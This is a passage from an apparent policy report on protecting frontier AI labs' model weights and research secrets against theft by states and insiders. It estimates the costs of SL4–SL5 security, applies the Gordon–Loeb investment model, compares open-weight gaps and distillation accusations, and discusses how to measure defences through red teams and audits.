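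According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry ensure that the theft of weights does not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. It is hard to see how Anthropic could meet that recommendation while sophisticated insiders remain out of scope.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI's policy and the law

The reported reviews did not rate Google DeepMind. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels based on what a model can do. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole field and don't show what level Google DeepMind has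 reached. The SL4 recommendation is one level below the Task Force's target for a lab that automates its research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also calls for stronger security as models become more capable, but describes the controls in its own terms instead of RAND's. That makes it harder for outsiders to tell which attackers OpenAI is trying to stop.

The law largely lets companies choose their level of protection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they handle several risks, including the theft of unreleased weights. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks and for the infrastructure they run on. Neither law mentions RAND's levels. A lab at SL3 could argue that its protection is adequate,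 and a regulator who disagreed would have to explain which attackers the lab should be able to stop.

### Why research secrets are harder to protect

A lab that secures its weights can still lose the ideas behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief with two years of insights could match a model using an eighth of the computing power. The thief would still need data, chips and time to train the new model.

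Most of the defences that work for weights depend on the size of the file. If outgoing data is capped at 32 kilobytes a second, stealing a terabyte takes about a year, but a ten-page description of a new training method could get out in a couple of seconds. And while a lab can keep its weights on a few machines, its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology without accessing the weights.

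Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to top-priority state operations. Some of the leaks would not involve a spy, such as when a researcher says too much at a conference.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the work they need. Suppose each person who knows a complete method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 39% if 500 people know the method and about 2% if 20 people do.

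Stronger protection means researchers learn less from each other. Measures at the first two levels are ordinary good practice, and a company can probably reach the third without becoming a very different kind of organisation. The top two may involve isolated offices, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to disrupt daily work more than equivalent protection for weights would, because they apply to conversations and documents as well as a central file.

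A lab that wants to keep its methods from a state has to secure its model weights first, because anyone who steals the weights can work out some of the methods behind the model.

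## Pricing the protection of model weights

Nobody appears to have published an itemised estimate of what it would cost to protect a frontier lab's weights at SL4 or SL5. A few people have roughly estimated the cost, and more have estimated how long it would take. A lab that needs a budget figure has to add up the individual costs itself. The example here does this for a site with one gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment and arrives at about $6.5 billion a year in the middle case. Slower research accounts for more than half of that.

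### What others have estimated

The only dollar figure for SL5 comes from Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, which says that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". The US government would own these facilities and run them with companies, after testing the ideas at small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. Nevo doesn't separate the cost of security from other costs. An ordinary 1 GW site costs roughly $37 billion, so most of his figure could be for chips and buildings that a lab would have bought anyway.

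Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, guessed in a 2024 talk that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He said he didn't have a well-calibrated estimate. He also said Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen, with plans to double. Even 100 people at $400,000 each would cost only $40 million a year, so his guess implies a company very different from the Anthropic he described.

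There is no dollar figure for SL4. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes a security expert who works with frontier labs and thought SL4 would need a "massive investment" and at least 18 months to two years. The report also puts the cost of a national project to build superintelligence at well over $300 billion a year, but that covers the whole project, including its data centres, and does not show how much security would cost.

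Some useful measures are cheap. Gladstone AI toured a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom described an attack costing about $20,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. Fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The attack would not steal model weights, but a lab that loses its secure site may have to move its weights to a less secure one.

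Other work on SL5 describes the task without pricing it. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, calls it "a massive infrastructural effort" in the talk *Security*. The Task Force's draft standard identifies what a lab has to start early but doesn't estimate the cost. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources needed to contain its models.

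### The formula and its base figures

The yearly cost of protection has three parts:

Yearly cost = capital extras ÷ years of use + yearly operating cost + slowdown × yearly research budget

Capital extras are a lab's costs beyond those of an ordinary site. If shielding adds $3 billion to the cost of a building that lasts 15 years, the extra cost in the formula is $200 million a year. The slowdown is the share of research output lost to security. A lab that spends $40 billion a year on research and gets 10% less done in effect loses $4 billion a year.

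Dividing a purchase price by the years of use leaves out the cost of raising the money. The research group Epoch AI includes this cost in a model of a typical 1 GW American data centre by charging 24% of the price of servers and networking and 13% of the price of the building each year. This is equivalent to dividing those prices by about 4.2 and 7.7 years respectively, and the example uses those figures.

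Epoch AI puts the total cost of such a site at $8.5 billion a year. The example assumes upfront costs of $25 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, including power and cooling. At Epoch AI's rates, these upfront costs come to about $7.6 billion a year, which leaves $0.9 billion for running costs. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that on Epoch AI's inputs, so the assumed split is at least consistent with the total.

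OpenAI is the best-documented case for estimating a research budget. The Next Web reported revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $21 billion a quarter, or $84 billion a year. The share spent on research isn't public. The $40 billion used in the example, a little under half of the annual total, is an assumption.

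### The building

The National Security Agency's Utah Data Center is probably the closest public comparison for a hardened building. It cost roughly $1.5 billion to build in the early 2010s and has a capacity of 65 megawatts. That is about $23 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million for the ordinary building in the example. Secrecy accounts for only part of the difference, because the agency's site also has to store intercepted communications for decades and keep running through emergencies. The comparison is a reasonable basis for a high case in which hardening doubles the cost of the building.

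Amazon's plans suggest a much smaller premium. In November 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in about 1.3 GW of AI computing for US government customers, some of it for secret and top-secret work. That is about $38 billion per GW, almost the same as the $37 billion assumed for an ordinary site. The comparison is rough, because part of the capacity is for unclassified work and Amazon can use its own cheaper chips. These differences could mask a premium of several billion dollars, but probably not one that doubles the price of the whole site. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which has a ceiling of $9 billion across four suppliers, is less useful for estimating the premium because it covers computing as well as protection.

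Hardening a data centre may also delay its opening. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Multiplying by ten gives $5 billion for a 1-gigawatt site. The middle case allows for a six-month delay and the high case for a year.

### Secure equipment and suppliers

No supplier sells the full set of shielded racks and secure chips in the SL5 draft, so there is no price to look up. The example assumes that equipment costs 10% more in the middle case. That 10% also has to cover lost performance. If encryption makes the chips 5% slower, the lab has to buy about 5% more of them, which uses half of the 10%.

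Developing these products also costs money. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing one leading-edge chip costs roughly $500 million. Adding security features to a chip that Nvidia is already designing should cost less, but a lab needs more than one component. For example, *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends replacing the small controllers that monitor each server. These controllers work even when the server is off and can read its most basic software, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of them. The middle case includes $2 billion for development over five years, enough for about four complete chip designs.

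Supply-chain checks are the hardest part to price. Gladstone AI wants data centre suppliers to be as secure as those for fighter jets, and a former intelligence official told it that the only guaranteed defence was full control of every component, from mining to installation. No public budget separates out the cost of securing a jet's supply chain. The example includes only inspecting components and suppliers, at 1% of the equipment's price in the middle case. Moving factories to trusted countries would cost far more, and no single lab could pay for it.

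According to Ladish, the US spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property in the F-35 fighter jet, but China still stole many of the designs by first breaking into less secure contractors.

### Staff, guards and monitoring

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons complex, spends roughly $1 billion a year protecting its sites, an average of about $125 million for each of the eight main ones. Its guards are trained and armed to stop an assault by people trying to steal enough plutonium for a bomb. An AI lab's guards need less firepower, but the lab also has to protect offices full of researchers.

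Staffing the protected rooms would cost about as much again. Under the two-person rule, each room would need nine full-time employees, so fifty rooms would need 450 people. At an assumed $250,000 each, that is about $110 million a year. Adding the nuclear complex's average spending on guards and a small amount for vetting brings the middle case to $300 million.

Vetting itself is cheap. In recent years, the US government has charged its agencies $5,000 to $6,000 for each top-secret background investigation. At $5,500 each, checking 5,000 people would cost $27.5 million. But a lab can't simply buy these investigations, and Thiergart thinks the official process is too slow for AI companies.

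The middle case assumes 1,000 specialists for monitoring and red teams, at $400,000 each. For comparison, Samsung reported 1,133 dedicated security staff in 2025 and a security budget of about $300 million. Samsung has far more employees and factories than a lab, but it is not trying to reach SL5.

Microsoft's programme after its 2023 breach was much larger. In September 2024 the company said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on it, about 15% of its workforce. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $8.5 billion a year. Much of that effort went into repairing decades of old products and accounts, which a young company mostly doesn't have. The percentage may be a better guide for an AI lab than the total. At a lab with 5,000 employees, 15% is 750 people.

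Responding to security alerts can cost a lab computing time as well as staff wages. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that this lost time complicates any decision to contain an attack. Based on Epoch AI's figures, shutting down a 1 GW site for a day to investigate wastes about $23 million. According to the same analysis, ordinary monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of data moving through an AI cluster, so a lab may need to develop its own.

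### The sum in three cases

The table adds up the costs of protection for one 1 GW site, with yearly costs in billions of dollars. The percentages, delays, development totals and staffing levels are assumptions, informed by comparators where any exist.

| Part | Inputs for low, middle and high | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened building | 10%, 25% or 100% on top of $12bn | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
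| Later opening | 0, 6 or 12 months at $5bn a year | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Secure equipment | 2%, 10% or 25% on top of $25bn | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Supply-chain checks | 0.5%, 1% or 4% of $25bn | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Development | $0.5bn, $2bn or $10bn over five years | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Vetted staff and guards | Yearly totals | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Monitoring and red teams | 250, 1,000 or 2,500 specialists | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
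| All parts except slower research | | 0.61 | 2.48 | 7.95 |
| Slower research | 5%, 10% or 20% of $40bn | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| **Total** | | **2.61** | **6.48** | **15.95** |

Slower research is the largest cost in every case, at 77% of the total in the low case, 62% in the middle and 50% in the high. With everything else at its middle value, the total is $4.5 billion a year with a 5% slowdown and $10.5 billion with a 20% slowdown. The slowdown costs more than everything else combined once it exceeds about 6%.

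If the lab needed three hardened sites to protect more computing, the combined cost of buildings, delays, equipment, checks and guards would roughly triple and exceed the $4 billion cost of slower research. The middle estimate of the total would rise to about $9.8 billion.

The cost also depends on how long the computing equipment lasts. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary site would cost about $13 billion a year instead of $8.5 billion if the equipment lasted only three years. The 10% premium for secure equipment would then add about $1 billion a year instead of $0.6 billion.

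A lab aiming for SL4 could leave out most of the shielding and the new chips, so the low case is the better starting point for estimating its costs. It would still have to isolate the systems that hold the weights, which would noticeably affect its researchers' work.

### How much slower would research be?

The most expensive part of the estimate is lost productivity, for which there is no good comparator. Classified laboratories don't publish how much faster they would work without their security rules, and no lab appears to have measured the effect of its own. Thiergart says that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, but doesn't estimate them.

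One way to estimate how much security slows research is to compare the delay it adds with the time an experiment takes. Suppose a team needs ten working days to design, run and analyse an experiment. If testing and signing the code adds one day, the team completes about 9% fewer experiments a year. Adding half a day means 5% fewer, and adding two and a half days means 20% fewer. The three cases therefore correspond to fairly modest delays.

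Approval delays reduce output more when experiments are short. If AI systems shorten a ten-day experiment to two days, an approval that takes half a day reduces the team's output by 20%. The SL5 draft partly avoids this, because experiments outside the weight enclaves don't need a full human review of each program. The lab could also automate the tests. But researchers studying the inside of a protected model have to work within the enclave, under its stricter rules.

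Losing staff could harm a lab more than delays would. A senior researcher told Gladstone AI that well over half of the research staff at frontier labs were born outside the US. If a lab employed only people who could get a US security clearance, it might lose far more than 20% of its output. This is a strong reason for the Task Force to prefer private vetting, even though it is weaker.

The formula probably understates the cost to a lab that is competing with others to release models. At 10% less output, a year's work takes about 13.3 months, so a new model would come out nearly six weeks late. The $4 billion includes the wasted research budget but not the revenue lost when customers move to a rival in those six weeks. If rivals had to meet the same standard, most of that loss would disappear.

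The middle case applies the slowdown to the whole research budget, but many researchers never need the weights of the best model. If the rules affected only half of the research, the cost would fall to $2 billion.

### As a share of revenue and data centre spending

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. The estimated total cost is 13% of that in the middle case, 5% in the low case and 32% in the high case. Excluding the cost of slower research, the middle case is 5% of revenue, about seven times the 0.69% that the average company in the 2025 IANS survey spent on security.

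Ladish's guess of a third of the budget would be about $28 billion a year at OpenAI's current costs. With the middle figures for everything else, protection would cost that much only if research slowed by 64%. Even with the high figures, research would have to slow by half. His guess therefore looks too high for a single protected site, although it could be right for a lab that put all its computing and staff behind SL5 defences.

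The up-front cost looks smaller next to what companies already spend on AI data centres. In the middle case, the building, equipment, checks and development cost an extra $7.75 billion, about a fifth of the price of an ordinary 1 GW site. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than $500 billion had gone into new American AI data centres by June 2026. One hardened site would have added less than 2% to that. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027. A small lab would find the protection harder to afford. If its revenue were $5 billion, the middle case would cost half of that, before counting any slowdown.

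### A smaller site for one model

A lab could start with a site that only runs a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for such facilities at SL5 and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended. The published summary gives no price.

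The same method gives a rough estimate for a site with 100 megawatts of equipment. At the middle percentages, the building, secure equipment and checks would add about $105 million a year. Guards and monitoring would add $200 million at their low values, and the design should need little new development. The total is about $0.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of OpenAI's revenue. If the lab would not otherwise have built the site, it would also have to pay the ordinary cost of about $850 million.

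This money buys the lab a less useful site. RAND says fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make such sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilots. A lab that wanted to keep training its best model would have to do so elsewhere, where a thief could take an earlier version of the weights. The small site suits a finished model that the lab has decided not to release, if the lab also deletes or protects every other copy.

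### What takes years

The table separates the parts of the protection a lab could have within months from those it has to order years ahead, and shows which costs labs could share.

| Part | Lead time | Could labs share the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap physical fixes, extra monitoring, red teams | Months | Tools yes, staff no |
| Guards and privately vetted staff | Months | No, each site needs its own |
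| Tools for working quickly inside an enclave | About a year for prototypes | Yes |
| Shielded building | More than a year, from the design stage | Design yes, construction no |
| Secure chips and controllers | Several years | Yes |
| Trusted suppliers | Years | Vetting of suppliers yes, inspection of deliveries no |

Moving to secure buildings is slow because a lab probably can't convert its existing ones. Gladstone AI knew of several teams studying whether an existing data centre could reach SL5, and they had preliminarily concluded that it couldn't. Preventing attackers from intercepting radio signals, for example, requires a gap between the servers and the building's walls, which changes the layout of the whole campus. Construction can take well over a year, and some electrical equipment has a waiting list of several years.

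Adding security features to chips takes even longer, because a lab that requests them after the design is final has to wait for the next generation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

Estimates of how long the work would take range from one year to five. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects the move from SL3 to SL5 to take about 12 months, assuming top-priority help from the US government and AI systems that do much of the research. Respondents to polls he cites from security workshops also thought that government help would probably be necessary and that six months would not be enough. Nevo's national programme would last two to three years. Ladish reported RAND's earlier view that some of the research and development might take up to five years.

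The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the Task Force's target for activating SL5 as three to six months, but this covers only the move to defences that already exist. A lab that hasn't built the site or ordered the chips can't activate SL5 at any price, so labs have to commit some of the capital before they know whether they will need it. In the middle case, the building premium is $3 billion and the first order of secure equipment adds $2.5 billion.

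### What labs could share

Development is the obvious cost for labs to share, since a secure chip works equally well for every lab that buys it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists hardware-enforced protection for model weights as a project. The Task Force plans to build prototypes and propose joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm.

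If four labs split the middle case's $2 billion equally, each would pay $0.1 billion a year instead of $0.4 billion, saving only about 5% of its total. In the high case, sharing would save $1.5 billion a year, or 9%. Each lab would still pay for its own buildings, guards and monitoring staff.

Tools that make secure work faster could save much more. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends developing them, possibly with a government subsidy, and claims that workable prototypes could be ready within a year. For a lab with a research budget of $40 billion, each percentage point cut from the slowdown saves $0.4 billion a year. A shared tool that cut the slowdown from 10% to 8% would save each lab $0.8 billion a year, twice the middle case's allowance for all development. Such a tool might simply test and sign a researcher's code in ten minutes instead of a day.

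## Deciding how much to spend and checking what it bought

Protecting a frontier lab's weights at one large site might cost about $6.5 billion a year. Whether the protection is worth buying also depends on the losses it would prevent. Economists usually start with the model in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which compares those losses with the cost of security.

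### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model uses four quantities:

- v is the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing extra on security.
- L is the loss from a breach.
- z is the extra spending.
- S(z,v) is the chance of a breach that remains after that spending.

In the original, v is the chance that an attack succeeds, and L already includes the chance that somebody attacks. For a lab whose weights several states want, it is simpler to treat an attack as certain.

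Without extra spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z,v)L, so the net benefit is (v − S(z,v))L − z. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore stop spending when the last dollar lowers the expected loss by one dollar, which happens when −(∂S/∂z)L = 1.

To get further, they had to assume a formula for S. They tried S = v/(az+1)^b and S = v^(az+1), where a and b describe how well spending works. With the second formula, the condition becomes −a ln(v) × v^(az+1) × L = 1. Multiplying both sides by z and writing y for −az ln(v) gives z = vL × y × e^(−y). The largest value of y × e^(−y) is 1/e, or about 37%, which it reaches when y is 1. The best amount to spend is therefore never more than vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. With the first formula, the maximum is (b/(b+1))^(b+1)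 of the expected loss, which is 25% when b is 1 and approaches 37% as b grows.

Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of losing its weights this year and would lose $20 billion if that happened. Its expected loss is $6 billion, so the ceiling on its spending is $6 billion ÷ e, or about $2.2 billion. Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount to spend is usually well below the ceiling. The table uses the first shape with b equal to 1.

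| Cost of halving the risk | Best amount to spend | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $0.67 billion | 4% |
| $0.5 billion | $1.23 billion | 9% |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 15% |
| $3 billion | $1.24 billion | 21% |
| $6 billion or more | Nothing | 30% |

Spending is highest in the middle of the table. A small budget buys enough protection when protection is cheap, and when it is very expensive, even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb similarly concluded that extremely vulnerable information may not be worth protecting.

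### Where the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where the loss could be catastrophic. In the model, a 1% chance of losing $20 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $200 million. A company should not treat the two as equal if losing $20 billion would bankrupt it.

The 37% also depends on the shape of S. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a shape that meets all of the model's conditions and justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings that limit arbitrarily close to 100%. In his examples, enough money removes almost all of the risk, and in the extreme case each dollar reduces the risk by nearly as much as the one before. If every dollar reduced the risk by the same amount and $5.9 billion removed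 all of it, a lab with an expected loss of $6 billion should spend the full $5.9 billion.

Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* that Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved the 37% limit for a generalised version of the model. Willemson's calculations are valid, so the proof must rest on assumptions that exclude his examples. Neither result helps a lab much unless it knows which shape its own spending follows. Willemson saw no reason to think either of the original shapes matched any real case.

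Security spending may also protect against states only once it passes a threshold. Gordon and Loeb knew that companies often have to buy security in large pieces, but assumed spending was continuous to simplify the mathematics. Suppose a theft would cost a lab $30 billion, and nothing less than a $6.5 billion site would hinder a state. If the site cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 5%, it reduces expected losses by $7.5 billion, so it is worth building. The 37% rule would limit the lab to $3.3 billion, about half the price of the site, which would give it no protection against a state. In practice, some of that money would still help against criminals, but a lab that isolates its network and overlooks one connection really can pay for most of a defence and get little protection.

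A state also adapts to what the lab does, whereas the model holds the threat fixed. Suppose the weights are worth $5 billion to a government and a top-priority operation costs it $1 billion. The operation is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. Lowering that chance from 30% to 21% would not deter the attack, but lowering it to 19% might. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker that calculates this way. The defender's best level of spending can then jump, and can be as high as the full loss L. Deterrence is much harder when the operation is cheap. If it cost $10 million, the same government would attack at any chance of success above 0.2%.

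The original model has only one period, so it leaves out the timing of spending. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that come in bursts and defences that become obsolete. In its simulations, a company that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does better than one that follows a fixed plan. A lab should therefore keep some money in reserve and budget for upkeep. If defences lose a fifth of their value each year, maintaining $1 billion worth of them costs $200 million a year.

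The most important omission is the loss to everyone else. Maréchal and colleagues describe a 2015 extension by Gordon and others, in which the best level of spending for society is higher by up to 37% of outsiders' expected loss. If the chance of theft is 30%, and a theft would cost the lab $20 billion and the public another $80 billion, the ceiling on spending rises from $2.2 billion to $11 billion. For society, a $6.5 billion site pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by 6.5 percentage points. For the lab alone, it would have to lower the chance by 32.5 points, which is impossible when the chance is only 30%. A board could therefore serve its shareholders by rejecting the site, even if that left the public badly exposed.

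None of these inputs has a measured value, so the model is more useful for testing a budget than for setting one. A security chief who asks for $1 billion and expects it to lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points is assuming that a theft would cost more than $10 billion. The board can then debate both the ten-point reduction and the $10 billion loss.

### Can a lab defend its weights against a state?

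All of this assumes that money can lower the chance of theft by a useful amount. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that it can if labs concentrate on the weights of their most important models. His main reason is that the files are large and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Customers and most researchers only need to send a model questions and get answers, so a data centre can restrict what passes through its cables and how fast. He doubts that labs can protect most of their research secrets.

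Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the private keys that underpin secure websites as precedents for securing something that must also stay usable. Thieves could make billions from some of those keys, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them every day.

The precedents are encouraging, but neither is very close to protecting model weights. A key is tiny and can stay inside one specialised chip, while a large model's weights are spread over many chips that are constantly in use. Microsoft and Coupang both lost signing keys, so even keys are safe only if their owners take enough care. Weights also differ from warheads because someone can steal a copy without removing the original. In that respect they are more like a bomb design, and Soviet spies obtained the design of the first American plutonium bomb.

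In an online discussion of SL5, a commenter who had worked in formal security argued the opposite. They said that no measures, short of not creating the model, could give 80% protection for two years against a state's top-priority operation. That standard corresponds to a chance of theft of about 11% a year. They objected that the file has to be in use and that RAND's list omits several standard spying techniques. They also predicted that companies would refuse to isolate their networks or secure their suppliers, and would adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent.

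The prediction about companies is more convincing. A lab under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to relax a rule that delays a release, and OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or below SL3 in December 2026. The claim of impossibility is harder to assess because nobody has built a full SL5 site for training and let a capable state attack it. Brundage relies partly on chips that shield the weights while using them, but he concedes that the available versions don't yet work at the scale of the largest models and haven't been tested enough.

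Even if the commenter is right about 80%, the spending could still be worthwhile. If a theft would cost society $100 billion, protection that raised the chance of keeping a model secret for two years from 20% to 50% would prevent $30 billion in expected losses. But a lab that treated 50% as safe might train a model that it should train only behind much better defences.

Brundage thinks no company could accept security that slowed its research by 50% while its rivals were only months behind. He proposes raising protection only for the models that need it, and having governments and companies share the cost of developing tools. He suggests free, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it, and tax credits for secure chips.

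Others think the government has to do more than subsidise. Sella Nevo expects companies to underinvest if left to market forces, and Anne Neuberger wants the law to require better security. A requirement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, since every lab would face the same delays. It would help less with vetting and other problems that a company cannot solve with money. Those need active help from the government.

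The lab's engineers should build and run the defences, while the US government sets the requirement, helps with vetting and tests the defences by attacking them. The government has some of the world's best attackers, who could test a lab far more realistically than a commercial firm can. But it also lost millions of personnel records and the CIA's own hacking tools, so it shouldn't run the defences itself. The requirement has to demand more than basic controls, because companies that can satisfy the law with those may stop there.

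### What a thief would gain

The value of secrecy depends on how soon others would have an equally good model anyway. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best of them are not far behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps can change quickly. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier.

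Other measurements put the gap higher:

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | One general index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Average on its own general index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
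| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that developers of open models train partly for the public ones, so a three-month gap probably understates what a thief would gain. Raschka also compares only released models, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

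A lab with a short lead can lose surprisingly little from a theft. If a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion lost a fifth of it for three months after its best public model was stolen, the loss would be $2.5 billion. With a 30% chance of theft, the Gordon–Loeb ceiling would be about $280 million. The loss could be much larger for an unreleased model that is a year ahead of anything public and can speed up research, because the thief might use the stolen copy to overtake the lab.

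Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers to many questions and training another model on them. This technique is called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distilling American models. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens, often through resellers that hid who was asking, and so developed models faster and more cheaply. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

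Some details of the accusation are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on sale by mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. Other evidence supports the general claim. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, cites figures from Anthropic of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is low enough for an account to look like an ordinary customer's.

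Distillation limits the value of guarding the weights of any model on public sale, because others can train an imitation on the answers the lab sells. The weights are still worth something, though. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the imitators cannot reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Brundage likewise thinks people overstate how much distillation achieves. The agencies recommend that labs look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. If these measures work, open models may fall further behind and the labs' weights will become more valuable to steal.

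Keeping a frontier model from attackers for even six months gives software companies time to find and fix flaws with it before attackers have its equal. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have come too close to the frontier for restrictions on AI hacking ability to matter much, which is plausible over several years. Secrecy gives a lab time, so a budget for it should go mainly to models for which a few months matter a great deal. An unreleased model is the clearest case, because outsiders can neither download nor query it.

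### Checking what the money bought

The absence of known thefts proves little, so a lab has to measure its defences directly, starting with how much of the lab each control covers.

A high coverage percentage can hide gaps that let an attacker in. If monitoring software runs on 98% of 5,000 machines, 100 machines have none, and an attacker needs only one of them. Cloudflare replaced thousands of stolen credentials, but the four it missed were enough to let an intruder back in. A lab should therefore report how many systems lack each control, who is responsible for them and when the gap will be closed. It also needs a list of every copy of the weights and every account that can read one, because it can't reliably calculate coverage without knowing the total.

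The next measurement is how long a red team can work before anyone notices. The acceptable time depends on how fast data can leave. Over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy, so noticing after an hour is too late. If hardware limits the connection to 32 kilobytes a second, copying takes a year, and a lab that needs a month to notice loses about a twelfth of the file. The CISA testers who went undetected for about five months could have copied roughly 40% of the file at that rate.

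The lab should give the testers a realistic starting point, such as an ordinary employee's laptop in one test and an administrator's account in the next. It should tell only a few people that a test is under way. It should also record how long the defenders took to notice the attack and to respond, because an alert protects very little if nobody acts on it for a week.

A few failed test attacks are only weak evidence that a system is secure. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 failures it could still be almost 10%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. Real tests are weaker evidence than these figures imply, because the same team tends to try the same things and so its attempts aren't independent. Red teams are therefore better at finding open routes than at certifying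 that none exist. Testing each stage of a theft separately helps, because a lab can repeat an attempt to get past the data limit far more often than a full operation.

Outside reviewers are necessary because the people who report these figures also want their budgets renewed. The reviewers need inside access, which RAND reportedly did not have when it assessed Anthropic. They should choose which machines to inspect, interview administrators without their managers, see the red team's full findings and report directly to the board. The lab could then publish the level it reached, the date and any major exceptions without revealing how an attacker might exploit them.

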